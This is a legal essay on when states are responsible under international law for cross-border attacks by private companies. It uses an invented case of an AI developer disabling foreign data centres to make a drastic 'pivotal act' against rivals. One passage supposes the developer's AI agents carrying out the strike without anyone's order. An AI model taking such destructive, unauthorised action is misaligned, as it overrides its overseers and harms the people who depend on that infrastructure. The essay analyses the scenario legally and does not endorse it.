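# State responsibility for attacks by corporations and other non-state actors

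## A private strike across borders and the basic rules it meets

The law of state responsibility determines when a state must answer to other states for breaking its international obligations, and what it then owes them. Its rules developed around the acts of governments, including those of soldiers, police, ministries and courts. The conduct of private people and companies matters mostly indirectly, through what their government did or failed to do about it. These rules fit poorly when a company attacks targets abroad on its own initiative, because the company does the damage while most of the legal duties rest on states.

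### An invented case

Suppose a private company that develops advanced AI announces that it has disabled AI data centres in several foreign countries. It lists the sites and says it wanted to stop its rivals from building something dangerous. No government claims any part in the strike. The company's home state is the country where it has its headquarters and whose courts and police have power over it. The struck states are the countries that have lost computing capacity. The company is a non-state actor, which in law means any person or group outside the machinery of a state. The case has three variants.

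1. The outage: the computers stop working for weeks, and nobody comes to harm.
2. The deadly strike: hardware is beyond repair, and people die because hospitals or power grids depended on it.
3. The warning: the developer adds that it will strike again if anyone rebuilds the centres. This can follow either an outage or a deadly strike.

The idea comes from writing on AI safety. Yudkowsky (2022) argued in *AGI Ruin* that whoever first has a sufficiently powerful AI must use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to keep everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is destroying all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs, though he says he does not advocate this.

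The developer's open claim of responsibility makes this case easier than most. Disputes over cyber operations tend to stall on who carried them out, and governments are often reluctant to name anyone. In August 2026 the Cyber Security Council of the United Arab Emirates announced that it had thwarted attacks on the country's aviation, energy and education sectors but did not name the party responsible, according to The National's *When does a cyber attack count as an act of war?* (2026). The developer's claim could be false, and a careful government would check it, but if it is true, only the legal questions remain.

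Russia and Ukraine have attacked data centres during their war, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four legal questions those attacks raise. The two states were already fighting, so the law of armed conflict governed what each could hit. By contrast, the struck states in the invented case are at peace with the developer's home state and must first work out whether that state has wronged them.

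### Who makes the law

States make international law themselves, by treaty and by custom, which is a general practice that states follow because they regard it as binding. The central treaty is the 1945 Charter of the United Nations. Article 2(4) forbids UN members to threaten or use force against other states. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Outside self-defence, the power to authorise force lies with the Security Council, which has fifteen member states, five of them with a veto.

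The International Court of Justice in The Hague decides disputes between states if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. Companies cannot sue or be sued there. The Court's judgments bind only the parties to the case, but governments and lawyers treat its reasoning as the best evidence of what the law is. Much of the law on private attackers comes from a handful of its decisions.

The UN General Assembly elects the 34 jurists of the International Law Commission to write down existing custom and propose improvements. The Commission cannot legislate, so its influence depends on whether courts and governments find its texts convincing, as they largely have with those on state responsibility.

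### The 2001 Articles and the two elements of a wrongful act

The International Law Commission took up state responsibility in 1955 and finished in 2001, after five special rapporteurs (the members who prepare the drafts). According to the Commission's guide to its own work, the first rapporteur, F.V. García-Amador, concentrated on injuries to foreigners and their property. In 1963 the Commission decided instead to give priority to the general rules of responsibility, whatever the subject matter, and handed the project to Roberto Ago. The project produced the 59 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts.

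The Articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly "took note" of them in 2001 and commended them to governments, leaving open whether they should become one. *State responsibility*, a page maintained by CCDCOE, NATO's cyber-defence research centre in Tallinn, includes official statements from many governments. Australia, Poland and Switzerland, among others, treat the Articles as largely reflecting customary law. Brazil was more guarded in 2021, pointing out that after 18 years of debate states still disagreed about the legal status of some of the rules. But it accepted as custom the definition of a wrongful act, which matters most here, and Russia relied on the same definition that year.

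Ago insisted on a distinction between primary and secondary rules, which the Articles follow throughout. Primary rules set out states' obligations, such as refraining from force, respecting treaties and protecting embassies. Secondary rules determine what follows when a state breaks a primary rule, and the Articles contain only secondary rules. They therefore provide the test for whether a particular state is responsible for the disabling of a data centre, but not for whether the act is unlawful.

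Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct, "consisting of an action or omission", is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is the legal step of treating what someone did as the conduct of a state, and it is separate from finding out who did it. The developer's announcement may prove that the developer carried out the strike, but attributing the strike to the home state depends on other tests, which consider matters such as the state's instructions and control.

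A state can also be responsible for an omission. In its commentary on Article 2, the International Law Commission (2001) observed that cases about omissions are at least as numerous as cases about positive acts, and that the two do not differ in principle. It gave two examples from the Court. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, Albania was responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did nothing to warn other states. In the 1980 case on the American hostages in Tehran, Iran was responsible because its authorities failed to act when the situation plainly called for steps to protect the embassy.

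A struck state could make either of two claims against the home state. It could argue that the strike was legally the home state's own act, which would make the home state responsible for the strike itself. Or it could argue that the home state's officials wrongly failed to prevent or stop the strike, which would make the home state responsible only for that failure. The second claim is usually easier to prove because the struck state need not show a link of command between government and company. It would also be accusing the home state of something much less grave than attacking another country, which matters a good deal to how it may respond.

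Under Article 3, a state cannot escape responsibility by pointing to its domestic law, even where that law obliged it to act as it did. The home state therefore cannot rely on the strike being legal under its own law, and it would find it very hard to argue that its law gave officials no power to intervene. Showing that nobody died or suffered any real injury in an outage would not necessarily be a defence either, because the Commission concluded that there is no general requirement of damage. Whether a breach needs damage, or fault, depends on the primary rule in question.

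A state responsible for a wrongful act must end the act if it is continuing and make full reparation for the injury. If circumstances require, the state must also offer assurances that the act will not be repeated. This duty is clearly relevant to the variant in which the developer threatens a second strike.

### The Tallinn Manual

The Commission did not draft its rules with computers in mind. Governments now broadly agree that existing international law applies to cyber operations but differ over how particular rules apply, according to CCDCOE's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*. For the detail, lawyers most often start from the Tallinn Manual, in which independent experts tried to restate the existing law for cyber operations rule by rule.

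Twenty scholars and practitioners wrote the first edition, the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), over three years. Each of its 95 rules has a commentary that records where the group disagreed. It concentrated on the most serious operations, those that might justify self-defence or form part of a war. The second edition, published in 2017, has 154 rules and also covers peacetime, including state responsibility and everyday intrusions far below the level of force. Nineteen experts wrote it under the direction of Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College and the University of Exeter.

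The Tallinn Manual has the authority of expert opinion. According to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual*, it represents only its authors' views and not those of NATO, the centre or any state, though some readers take it for NATO doctrine because NATO's centre in Tallinn organised the drafting. It is also unclear how far governments act on it. *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, by Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany, compares the second edition with later state practice, and its title raises the possibility that the Manual goes unused. Mačák's *On the Shelf, but Close at Hand* joined the debate with a title that partly concedes this.

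Governments' statements carry more weight than the Tallinn Manual, since governments make the law, but only 37 states, fewer than one in five UN members, have published positions on international law in cyberspace, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute. On many points the Manual remains the fullest text available, so a Tallinn rule is a good first guess at the law, to be checked against what states have said.

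A third edition is under way, so the 2017 text is still the one in use. The University of Reading announced that Schmitt would direct the new edition and serve as one of two general editors. In 2021 the CCDCOE invited experts around the world to propose changes to the 2017 rules in light of what states had since said and done. Just Security's *Marko Milanovic*, an undated profile of the other general editor, describes the project as ongoing.

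### Why the law hardly binds the company itself

The struck states have little basis in international law for a complaint against the developer itself. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* puts its rule on non-state actors, Rule 33, in a short chapter headed "Cyber operations not per se regulated by international law", whose only other rule covers peacetime espionage. The Commission likewise left the responsibility of entities other than states outside its Articles.

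This is because the ban on force in Article 2(4) binds the members of the United Nations, which are all states. A government that disabled the data centres might breach that ban or the sovereignty of the struck states, but the usual view is that a company doing the same for its own reasons breaches neither, because it never owed those duties. Schmitt and Watts, in a survey of cyber activities by and against non-state actors, write that public international law still primarily governs relations between states, even when private companies are involved, but they warn against concluding that the law has no bearing on such activities. It applies to them mostly through the states connected to the company.

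International criminal law applies to individuals, but a private developer's chief executive who ordered an attack on foreign countries would normally fail two conditions for the crime of aggression. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, the person must be in a position to control or direct the political or military action of a state, and the underlying act must be a state's use of armed force. The Court could not try the company either, because it tries only human beings. War crimes are not limited to leaders, but they require an armed conflict, and it is doubtful that a single strike by a company would start one.

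The developer is still subject to domestic criminal law. Almost every country criminalizes breaking into computers, destroying property and causing deaths, so the struck states could open prosecutions and request extradition. In practice, though, the suspects, the evidence and most of the company's assets are probably in the home state, so the struck states need that government's cooperation. If it refuses, they again face the question of what they may lawfully do to the home state.

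### The ladder of responses

Governments usually rank the lawful responses by severity, with each harsher response requiring a graver wrong. Estonia did so in 2021, listing retorsion, countermeasures and, in the case of an armed attack, self-defence.

| Response | What the struck state may do | What must have happened first |
|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | Unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as expelling diplomats | Nothing; it is always lawful |
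| Countermeasure | Set aside, for a time and without force, an obligation it owes to the wrongdoing state, to make that state comply | An internationally wrongful act by that state |
| Self-defence | Use force, as far as necessary and proportionate | An armed attack |

In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the Court distinguished the gravest uses of force, which amount to armed attacks, from lesser ones. The National reads that judgment as a scale that rises from breaches of sovereignty through unlawful intervention and the use of force to armed attack. A wrong at any level can entitle the injured state to take countermeasures, but in the Court's view only an armed attack entitles it to use force in self-defence. A state can therefore suffer an unlawful use of force and still have no right to respond with force.

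Sources disagree about how often a cyber operation has reached the top of the scale. The National puts two cases there: the Stuxnet virus, which damaged Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the cyber attacks that cut power in Ukraine in 2015. Canada's government wrote in 2022 that states had widely interpreted all publicly known malicious cyber activities as falling below the thresholds of force and armed attack. Canada's statement is the better guide to how governments have behaved. A state that claimed self-defence after an outage would therefore be asking others to accept something new. After a deadly strike, it would have a far stronger argument about scale, but it would still have to show that an attack by a private company counts as an armed attack, which is a separate controversy.

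Retorsion needs no legal justification, so the struck states could expel the home state's diplomats on the day of the announcement. Countermeasures, however, are lawful only against a state that has wronged the state taking them. If a struck state suspends its obligations under a trade agreement with the home state, it must show either that the strike is attributable to the home state or that the home state's officials failed in a duty of their own. If it can show neither, the suspension is itself a wrongful act, and the home state may take countermeasures in return.

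## Attribution: when a company's act counts as the state's own

The more serious of the two claims an attacked state can make is that the attack was legally the home state's own act. A state can act only through human beings, as Milanovic (2020) points out, and in theory the law could attribute to it whatever any national, resident or company of the country does. The International Law Commission gave two reasons why the law does not do this. It said that responsibility should be limited to conduct that engages the state as an organisation, and that the law should recognise the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

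Private conduct is therefore not automatically the conduct of the state. In 1923 gunmen on Greek territory killed the Italian chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the border between Greece and Albania. The League of Nations referred the legal questions to a panel of jurists, who concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or to pursue and try the criminal. By the same reasoning, the home state is not responsible for the developer's strike merely because the company has its headquarters, staff and bank accounts there.

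According to the Commission's commentary on the 2001 Articles, the exceptions form a closed list, so a state is not responsible for private conduct outside it unless the state has given a specific undertaking or guarantee. Two of the exceptions, for officials on loan to another state and for rebels who win power, do not apply to a company's strike.

### The exceptions

Article 4 attributes to the state the conduct of its organs, meaning the people and bodies that make up its organisation, from ministries, courts and armed forces down to local councils. Domestic law normally settles who is an organ, but a government cannot escape responsibility by refusing to recognise a body as one. The International Court of Justice also treats any group that depends completely on the state as an organ. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, applied these rules in 2026 to hackers who serve governments.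 Its examples of organs include Israel's Unit 8200 and hacking units within the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. It says a company under contract to a state might also qualify, but this depends on the contract and may be hard to prove. A developer with its own board, investors and customers almost certainly would not be an organ.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the state that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private security firm that runs a prison or an airline with delegated powers over immigration. The state is responsible for what such a body does when exercising that authority, whoever owns it, and an attacked state need not prove that officials controlled the act. In the Commission's example, a railway company's use of its police powers counts as the state's conduct, but its ticket sales do not. An AI developer would come under Article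 5 only if the law gave it some public function, such as policing foreign computer networks, and it carried out the attack while performing that function. A law that merely allowed companies to hack back at intruders would probably not be enough, because the Commission excluded laws that permit self-help or self-defence by citizens generally. Under Article 7, the state is responsible even when a body covered by Article 5 exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.

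Most arguments about companies depend on Article 8, which attributes to a state the conduct of anyone who is in fact acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of these is sufficient. Instructions are the simplest. If a minister asked the developer to disable the data centres, the strike would be the home state's act, even though the company is private and sabotage is not a normal function of government. Attribution is less clear when a company goes further than its instructions. Suppose the home state hires the developer to trace an intrusion, and the developer does so but then wrecks the servers it finds abroad. In general, a state that gives lawful instructions to private people does not assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully, so attribution would depend on whether the wrecking was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it.

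Article 9 deals with private people who exercise governmental authority because the officials are absent and the circumstances call for someone to step in. After Iran's revolution in 1979, for example, Revolutionary Guards ran immigration and customs checks at Tehran airport. A developer could similarly argue that it had to act because governments had failed to control dangerous AI. The wording also covers officials who are failing to exercise their functions in some specific respect. But the Commission had in mind revolutions, occupations and places where a government has lost control, and a government that has chosen a lenient AI policy is not absent in this sense. Disabling computers in other countries is also not one of a government's ordinary functions.

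Under Article 11, private conduct also counts as an act of the state if the state "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. The exceptions for organs, empowered bodies, instructions and absent officials depend on the circumstances at the time of the act. Adoption is the one exception a government could still meet after the developer's announcement, because it depends on what the government does later.

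The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies these rules to cyber operations with little change. Its Rule 15 covers state organs and bodies with governmental authority. Rule 17 attributes the operations of non-state actors to a state that instructs, directs or controls those actors, or that acknowledges and adopts the operations. Governments have mostly taken the same position in statements collected in CCDCOE's *Attribution*. Brazil added in 2021 that the technical difficulty of tracing cyber operations does not justify lowering the standard for attribution.

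### Effective control and overall control

The dispute over how much control Article 8 requires began with Nicaragua's case against the United States before the International Court of Justice. In the 1980s the United States backed the contras, armed groups fighting the Nicaraguan government. It financed, organised, trained and equipped them and helped them choose targets. Nicaragua argued that this made all their conduct attributable to the United States, including their atrocities against civilians. In 1986 the Court held that even general control over a force that depended heavily on the United States did not show that the United States had directed those crimes. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. The Court did hold the United States responsible for its part in attacks on Nicaraguan ports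 and oil installations, which American agencies had planned, directed and paid others to carry out.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a looser view in 1999. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was on trial for crimes against civilians and prisoners in north-western Bosnia. Some of the charges could succeed only if the war was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of the Yugoslav government in Belgrade. The trial judges had followed the Nicaragua judgment, but the Appeals Chamber declined to, saying it did not see why the law should require a high threshold of control in every situation.

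In *Tadić* (1999), the Appeals Chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a state is responsible for the acts of an organised group if it has "overall control" of the group. The state must help plan and supervise the group's military operations, as well as finance and equip it, but need not have ordered each act. The judges were concerned that states would otherwise use private people for work they did not want their own officials to do, and disown them when they broke the law. They kept a stricter test for individuals and unorganised groups.

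Bosnia relied on the Tadić judgment when it sued Serbia for genocide. In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army, which Belgrade had supplied and helped to pay, killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. In 2007 the International Court of Justice kept to effective control rather than adopt Tadić's overall control test, for three reasons. The first was that the tribunal in Tadić tried individuals and had no need to rule on the responsibility of states. This reason is weaker, because it concerns the tribunal's authority more than the merits of its test. The second was that a test suitable for deciding whether a war is international need not suit the question of whether a state is responsible for a specific act within it. The Court's main objection was that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and overall control stretches the necessary link between conduct and responsibility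 "almost to breaking point". The Court found that Serbia had not committed the genocide through the Bosnian Serb army, but had failed in its separate duty to prevent it.

Bosnia had also argued that because genocide consists of many separate acts, the Court should look at control over the campaign as a whole. The Court replied that the rules of attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrong unless a special rule clearly says so. So a state could not ask for a more lenient test on the ground that a private strike on its AI infrastructure is exceptionally dangerous.

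| Test | What a struck state would have to show about the developer |
|---|---|
| Complete dependence (treated as an organ) | The company had no real autonomy and was in effect an instrument of the home state |
| Effective control | Officials controlled this strike, including its start, the way the company carried it out and its end |
| Overall control | The home state gave the company money, equipment or operational support and helped to organise or plan its operations, whether or not officials knew of this strike |

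The choice of test would make no difference to a developer with no operational ties to its government, but it would matter a great deal for one that regularly carries out cyber operations for the defence ministry. Under the overall control test, that developer's home state could be responsible for a strike that no official had heard of. The state that was attacked would first have to persuade a court that a company is the kind of organised group the tribunal meant. A company has a hierarchy and a chain of command, but the tribunal was thinking of armies and armed bands.

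Effective control is the safer guide to the law on this point. It is the test used by the court that would hear a dispute between the states, and CCDCOE reports that Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway have expressly endorsed it for cyber operations. The International Committee of the Red Cross favours overall control. Chatham House describes that test as generally sufficient in the law of armed conflict, but that law would not normally govern a company's strike in peacetime. The Commission left some flexibility, calling the matter one "for appreciation in each case". In its 2021 statement, Germany requires control over a specific operation or set of operations but not detailed technical knowledge. On that view, a ministry that chose the data centres and the date could not avoid responsibility by saying it did not know how the code worked.

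### Adoption: the Tehran hostages

On 4 November 1979 several hundred militants overran the United States embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage, along with two other Americans, a teacher and a businessman. The militants called themselves the Muslim Student Followers of the Imam's Policy, after Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the revolution. The next day others occupied the American consulates in Tabriz and Shiraz. Röling (1980), in *Aspects of the Case concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff*, calls the events clear and undisputed. The captors demanded that the United States extradite the deposed Shah, whom it had admitted for medical treatment, and return his wealth.

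The United States took the case to the International Court of Justice within weeks. On 15 December the Court ordered Iran, pending final judgment, to return the embassy and ensure the hostages' release. Iran did neither, and it sent letters instead of taking part in the March 1980 hearings. The Court gave judgment on 24 May.

The International Court of Justice's *United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980) treats the attack and the long occupation separately. The Court found no evidence that any Iranian authority had instructed the militants to seize the embassy. Days earlier Khomeini had urged students to step up their attacks on the United States, but the Court considered this too general to count as an authorisation. It held that his reported telephone call congratulating the militants on the evening of the attack did not change the private character of what they had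 already done. Iran was still responsible for its own failure to protect the embassy. Its forces had stood by, although its authorities had quickly ended an earlier occupation of the same building in February 1979.

The legal position changed on 17 November, when Khomeini decreed that the occupation would continue, and the hostages would remain, until the United States returned the Shah and his property. Other Iranian authorities complied with this policy and repeatedly endorsed it. The Court held that their approval, and the decision to prolong the situation, turned the continuing occupation and detention "into acts of that State". The militants had become Iran's agents, so Iran was now responsible for holding the hostages as well as for failing to protect them. The Court ordered Iran to release them and make reparation. Iran did not release the last of them until January 1981.

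The Court did not need to decide whether adoption reached back to the day of the attack, because Iran was already responsible for that period on another ground. The Commission thought there was good reason to give a clear and unqualified adoption retroactive effect. It cited an arbitration over lighthouses, in which Greece was held responsible for a breach of contract that Crete had begun while still under Ottoman rule, partly because Greece had endorsed and continued it. Retroactive effect would be important in the invented case. In Tehran the government could prolong the occupation, but a strike on a data centre may be over in minutes, so an adoption that applied only from the date of the government's statement might cover little of the attack.

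The variant in which the developer threatens to strike again is closer to the Tehran case. If the home state told other countries to leave the centres in ruins or be attacked by the company again, it would be using a private threat as an instrument of its own policy, as Iran did with the hostages.

The words of approval that the Court quoted in 1980 were sufficient in their context, but the Commission warned against generalising from them because governments often approve of conduct in international controversies without accepting responsibility for it. Under Article 11, the state must identify the conduct and clearly and unequivocally make it its own. A court may infer this from the state's behaviour, and the state may adopt only part of what happened. Ireland set a lower threshold in its 2023 statement on cyber operations, suggesting that support, approval or even acquiescence might show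 that a state had taken ownership of an act. An attacked state that relied on Ireland's view would have to explain why silence should count as clear and unequivocal adoption.

If the home state adopted the strike, the strike could also become a breach of international law, even if it was not one while it was only the developer's act. According to the Commission, whether the conduct was wrongful depends on the adopting state's obligations, even if international law did not regulate the private party that carried it out. Here, those obligations include the duty to refrain from force.

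### Developers with ties to the government

Few large AI developers are as detached from their governments as the one in the invented case. If a developer had large defence contracts, their value would do very little to prove that the state was responsible for an attack, since heavy American subsidies did not make the contras' conduct attributable to the United States. The state that was attacked would need to find an order, or a contract that covered the operation. It might discover that the attack came from computers the company runs for the defence ministry. Rule 7 of the 2013 edition of the Tallinn Manual treats the use of government infrastructure as an indication that the state is associated with an operation, but not as sufficient evidence to attribute the operation to it.

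A state's ownership of a company is not usually enough to make the company's acts its own, because international law generally respects the separate identity of companies, even those that a state has created by statute and owns outright. The tribunal that settled claims between Iran and the United States after the revolution dealt with many such companies. In one case Iran's national oil company had seized a firm's property, and the tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to bring it about. It did attribute companies' acts to the state where the state had used its stake to achieve a particular outcome. If the home state held a third of the developer's shares, the attacked states would therefore want the minutes of board meetings. It would be strong evidence if a government-appointed director had pushed the strike through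 on a ministry's instructions, but not if the director had merely sat on the board.

Government evaluators who test a developer's models on its premises before release are state officials, and whatever they do in that role is the state's conduct. But their presence does not give the state control over everything the company does. If an evaluator suggested a target, that alone would not meet the threshold of Article 8 on Chatham House's reading. The case is hardest if the evaluators could have blocked the operation and did not. CCDCOE describes effective control as the ability to control an operation's beginning, course and end, and a veto looks like part of that. But the Commission required that the state actually directed or controlled the specific operation, and an unused veto is weak evidence of that. The evaluators' knowledge would better support the other claim, that officials failed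 to prevent the strike.

The same goes for officials who learned of the plan and let it proceed. In Chatham House's reading, a state that tolerates a hacker group or gently encourages it from a distance is not responsible for the group's operations. It is less clear whether a state is responsible for an act it consented to. In 1960 a group of Israelis captured Adolf Eichmann, one of the organisers of the Holocaust, in Buenos Aires and later flew him to Israel. The Security Council's resolution implied that the Israeli government had at least known of the plan and consented to it. The Commission still said only that the captors "may" have acted on Israel's instructions or under its control. It added that later adoption by a state can resolve such doubts. If the developer had asked a minister for permission and received it, the attacked state would argue that this was an authorisation, which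 courts widely accept as a ground for attribution. The minister would say that he had merely not objected, and the result would depend on the exact words used.

A president who praises the strike afterwards has probably not adopted it. In 1980 the Court found that Khomeini's congratulations were not enough, even though he was the leader of the revolution and gave them on the night of the attack. In 2017 President Putin spoke of the theoretical possibility that patriotic hackers had interfered in American elections. Chatham House doubts that such remarks would meet Article 11 on their own, but thinks they might have if he had unequivocally endorsed the hacking as part of a Russian state effort. Benefiting from private conduct does not amount to adopting it either. In 2002 the Yugoslavia tribunal considered the case of a suspect whom unknown men had seized in Serbia and Montenegro and delivered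 to the NATO-led force in Bosnia. It held that the force had benefited from the abduction but had not adopted it. A home state whose AI industry gained a lead from the strike could make the same argument.

In the last case, the developer's AI agents disable the data centres without anyone's order, and the company claims the result afterwards. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that attribution requires human conduct. She argues that an operator with no real influence over a system may have done nothing attributable to the state, but that investigators can always trace the outcome to human choices in developing, buying or deploying the system. Other scholars see little difficulty, because whatever a state's armed forces do in an official capacity is the state's conduct, whether or not they use AI.

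That debate concerns systems that states use. When the agents belong to a private developer, Boutin's method traces their conduct to the company's engineers and managers, which does not help the attacked state attribute it to the government. Article 8 would be even harder to satisfy, since officials can hardly have directed an operation that nobody planned. The answer would probably be different if a ministry had deployed the developer's agents itself, because the relevant choice would then be an official's. The state would also struggle to excuse itself by saying that the agents had exceeded their instructions.

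### Whether the tests are too narrow

Almost all of these cases end without attribution, which critics regard as a flaw in the law. Chatham House reports calls to replace effective control with overall control or an even looser "soft control". The critics point out that the current tests date from a time when proxies fought with guns and tanks, which mostly only states could supply. Hackers can now buy what they need cheaply, without depending on any state. The argument is stronger for AI developers, which make the powerful technology themselves. A government may depend on its leading developer more than the developer depends on it, so a test based on the company's dependence may not be met even where the two work closely together.

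A looser test would make states answer for companies they do not control, which was the Court's objection in 2007. Depending on how it defined control, it could also weigh most heavily on governments that supervise their developers closely, and so discourage them from sending evaluators into those companies. Chatham House argues that changing the rules would take years, and that the states that benefit from the difficulty of attribution would not agree to it. It suggests that holding states responsible for harbouring and inciting hackers on their territory may be more fruitful. That approach does not require attributing the hackers' acts to the state, because it concerns what the state itself did or failed to do.

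Recent practice has left the tests largely unchanged. Governments have publicly blamed other states for many cyber operations, but according to Chatham House none has explicitly linked such an accusation to a violation of international law. The most prominent recent success in attribution concerned conventional warfare. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, a case about the fighting in eastern Ukraine and the shooting down of a Malaysian airliner there in 2014. The court held that the armed separatists became Russian state organs under Article 4 once Russia had formally integrated them into the hierarchy of its armed forces.

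The judgment is of limited help against a company that acts alone, but it shows what would happen if the home state took over the developer. Russia has partly done this with the Wagner Group, a private military company. Since Wagner's leader died in 2023, the defence ministry has directly overseen many of the group's former operations in Africa. If the home state placed the developer's cyber teams under military command after the strike, their later operations would count as the state's own. The original strike would remain a private act unless the government adopted it as well.

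### Who did it, whose act it is, and what proof is needed

"Attribution" can mean several things, which disputes about cyber attacks often confuse. Investigators use malware, network traffic and patterns of behaviour to establish who carried out an operation, and lawyers then apply the Articles to those facts. A government may publicly name a culprit without much rigour in either step, since the decision to name someone is political. How much proof an attacked state needs depends on what it intends to do.

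The usual standard for a state considering a response is reasonableness, meaning that it must act as reasonable states would in similar circumstances, weighing how reliable, direct and specific its information is. Estonia's government said in 2019 that absolute certainty is not necessary. Many governments, including those of the United Kingdom, the United States, France and Germany, also hold that they have no legal duty to publish their evidence. But CCDCOE notes that even a reasonable mistake does not excuse countermeasures against the wrong state. Courts can be stricter. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice required fully conclusive evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, and it applied the same standard to attribution. A state that has been attacked might therefore reasonably believe that the attacker's home state ordered the attack and still lose its case before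 the Court.

The developer's public claim is strong evidence of who carried out the strike, if the technical traces agree, but it does not settle whether the strike was legally an act of the state. That is true whether the company says that ministers approved the strike or that it acted alone. In the Nicaragua case the Court gave particular weight to statements by high officials who acknowledged facts unfavourable to their own state, but a chief executive does not speak for the state. Even official assurances that an operation was private may fail to convince. After the capture of Eichmann, Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, told the Security Council that his captors were a "volunteer group", and the Council still adopted its resolution.

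The company's claim of responsibility helps its home state in one respect. Victims of an anonymous attack sometimes argue that only a government could have carried out something so sophisticated. That argument is weaker here because the company has its own motive and, very likely, the necessary skill. A victim state that wants to blame the home state has to produce evidence that the government instructed or controlled the company, and the home state's officials can wait for that evidence.

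The claim also harms the home state, because foreign governments then know which company to investigate. The states that were attacked can ask about the company's contracts, its shareholders and any officials who worked on its premises. From the day of the announcement, the home state can no longer say it did not know which company carried out the attack. It has legal power over that company, and if the announcement includes a threat, the state also knows what may happen next.

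## Due diligence: the duty to stop private actors harming other states

If an attacked state cannot find that the company's home state ordered, controlled or adopted the strike, it can still claim that the home state's officials should have prevented or stopped it. This claim rests on the duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to keep people under its power from using its territory to injure other states. The company's act remains private, and the state is responsible only for its own failure to take those steps. The International Court of Justice drew this distinction in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, explaining that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private polluters even if their pollution is not the state's own act.

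Max Huber gave the usual reason for the duty in 1928, when he arbitrated a dispute between the United States and the Netherlands over the island of Palmas. A state has the exclusive right to govern its own territory, so foreign police cannot come in to deal with a danger there. In return, Huber reasoned, the state must protect the rights of other states within that territory. The duty is older than his ruling. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025) traces it to nineteenth-century disputes over neutrality in war and the safety of foreigners and diplomats. Ridings leads the International Law Commission's current project on the subject.

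### Warships, fumes and mines

During the American Civil War the Confederate navy ordered ships from private British yards. Britain was neutral, and its law forbade anyone to equip a warship there for use against a friendly state, but the builders delivered the ships without guns and claimed this was legal. The American minister in London gave the government evidence about a ship being built at Birkenhead, near Liverpool. The papers then stayed for days with a law officer who had fallen ill. On 29 July 1862, the day that legal advice to seize the ship reached ministers, it left on a supposed trial run and never returned. It took on guns in the Azores and, as the *Alabama*, captured or burned more than sixty American merchant ships.

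In the 1871 Treaty of Washington, Britain and the United States sent the American claims to five arbitrators in Geneva and set the rules they would apply. A neutral government had to use due diligence to prevent the fitting out of any vessel that it had "reasonable ground to believe" was meant for war against a country it was at peace with. Britain argued that this required only the care governments ordinarily take in domestic affairs. The arbitrators held that the care must be in exact proportion to the risk that a failure would pose to the warring parties, and they did not accept weak British legislation as an excuse. In September 1872 they ordered Britain to pay 15.5 million dollars in gold for the damage done by the Confederate ships *Alabama*, *Florida* and, for part of its voyage, *Shenandoah*.

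The award is better evidence of what diligence involves than of a general duty to exercise it. Britain denied that the treaty's rules had been law in 1862 but agreed that the arbitrators could judge its conduct by them. Governments also found "due diligence" hard to apply, and when they codified the law of neutrality at sea in 1907, they instead required a neutral government to use "the means at its disposal".

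In the *Trail Smelter* case, a private company's lead and zinc smelter in British Columbia sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and timber. The United States complained to Canada, which agreed in a 1935 treaty to pay $350,000 for damage up to the start of 1932 and to let arbitrators assess later damage. In 1938 the arbitrators awarded another $78,000 for the period to October 1937, out of an American claim of about $2 million. In 1941 they found no further damage but set limits on the smelter's emissions. They also stated the principle for which lawyers remember the case, that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, so as to cause serious injury by fumes in another.

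Canada had agreed in the treaty to pay for proven damage, so the arbitrators did not have to decide whether its officials had been careless. They also provided for compensation if the fumes did damage despite full compliance with the new limits. The case is therefore closer to a guarantee against harm than to a duty of care, and later courts have cited its principle without adopting the guarantee.

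The modern formula for this duty comes from the *Corfu Channel* case. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The United Kingdom could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice accepted that a minefield in Albania's waters did not by itself show that Albania knew about it. But because a victim state cannot easily investigate inside another state, the Court allowed it to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

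In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice concluded that Albania must have known about the mines. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel in the months before the explosions, and naval experts who visited the coast concluded that lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Albanian authorities also gave no warning, although they had nearly two hours between the report of the approaching ships and the first explosion. The Court held in 1949 that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" against the rights of other states. It ordered Albania to pay £843,947. Albania refused for decades and settled for $2 million in the 1990s.

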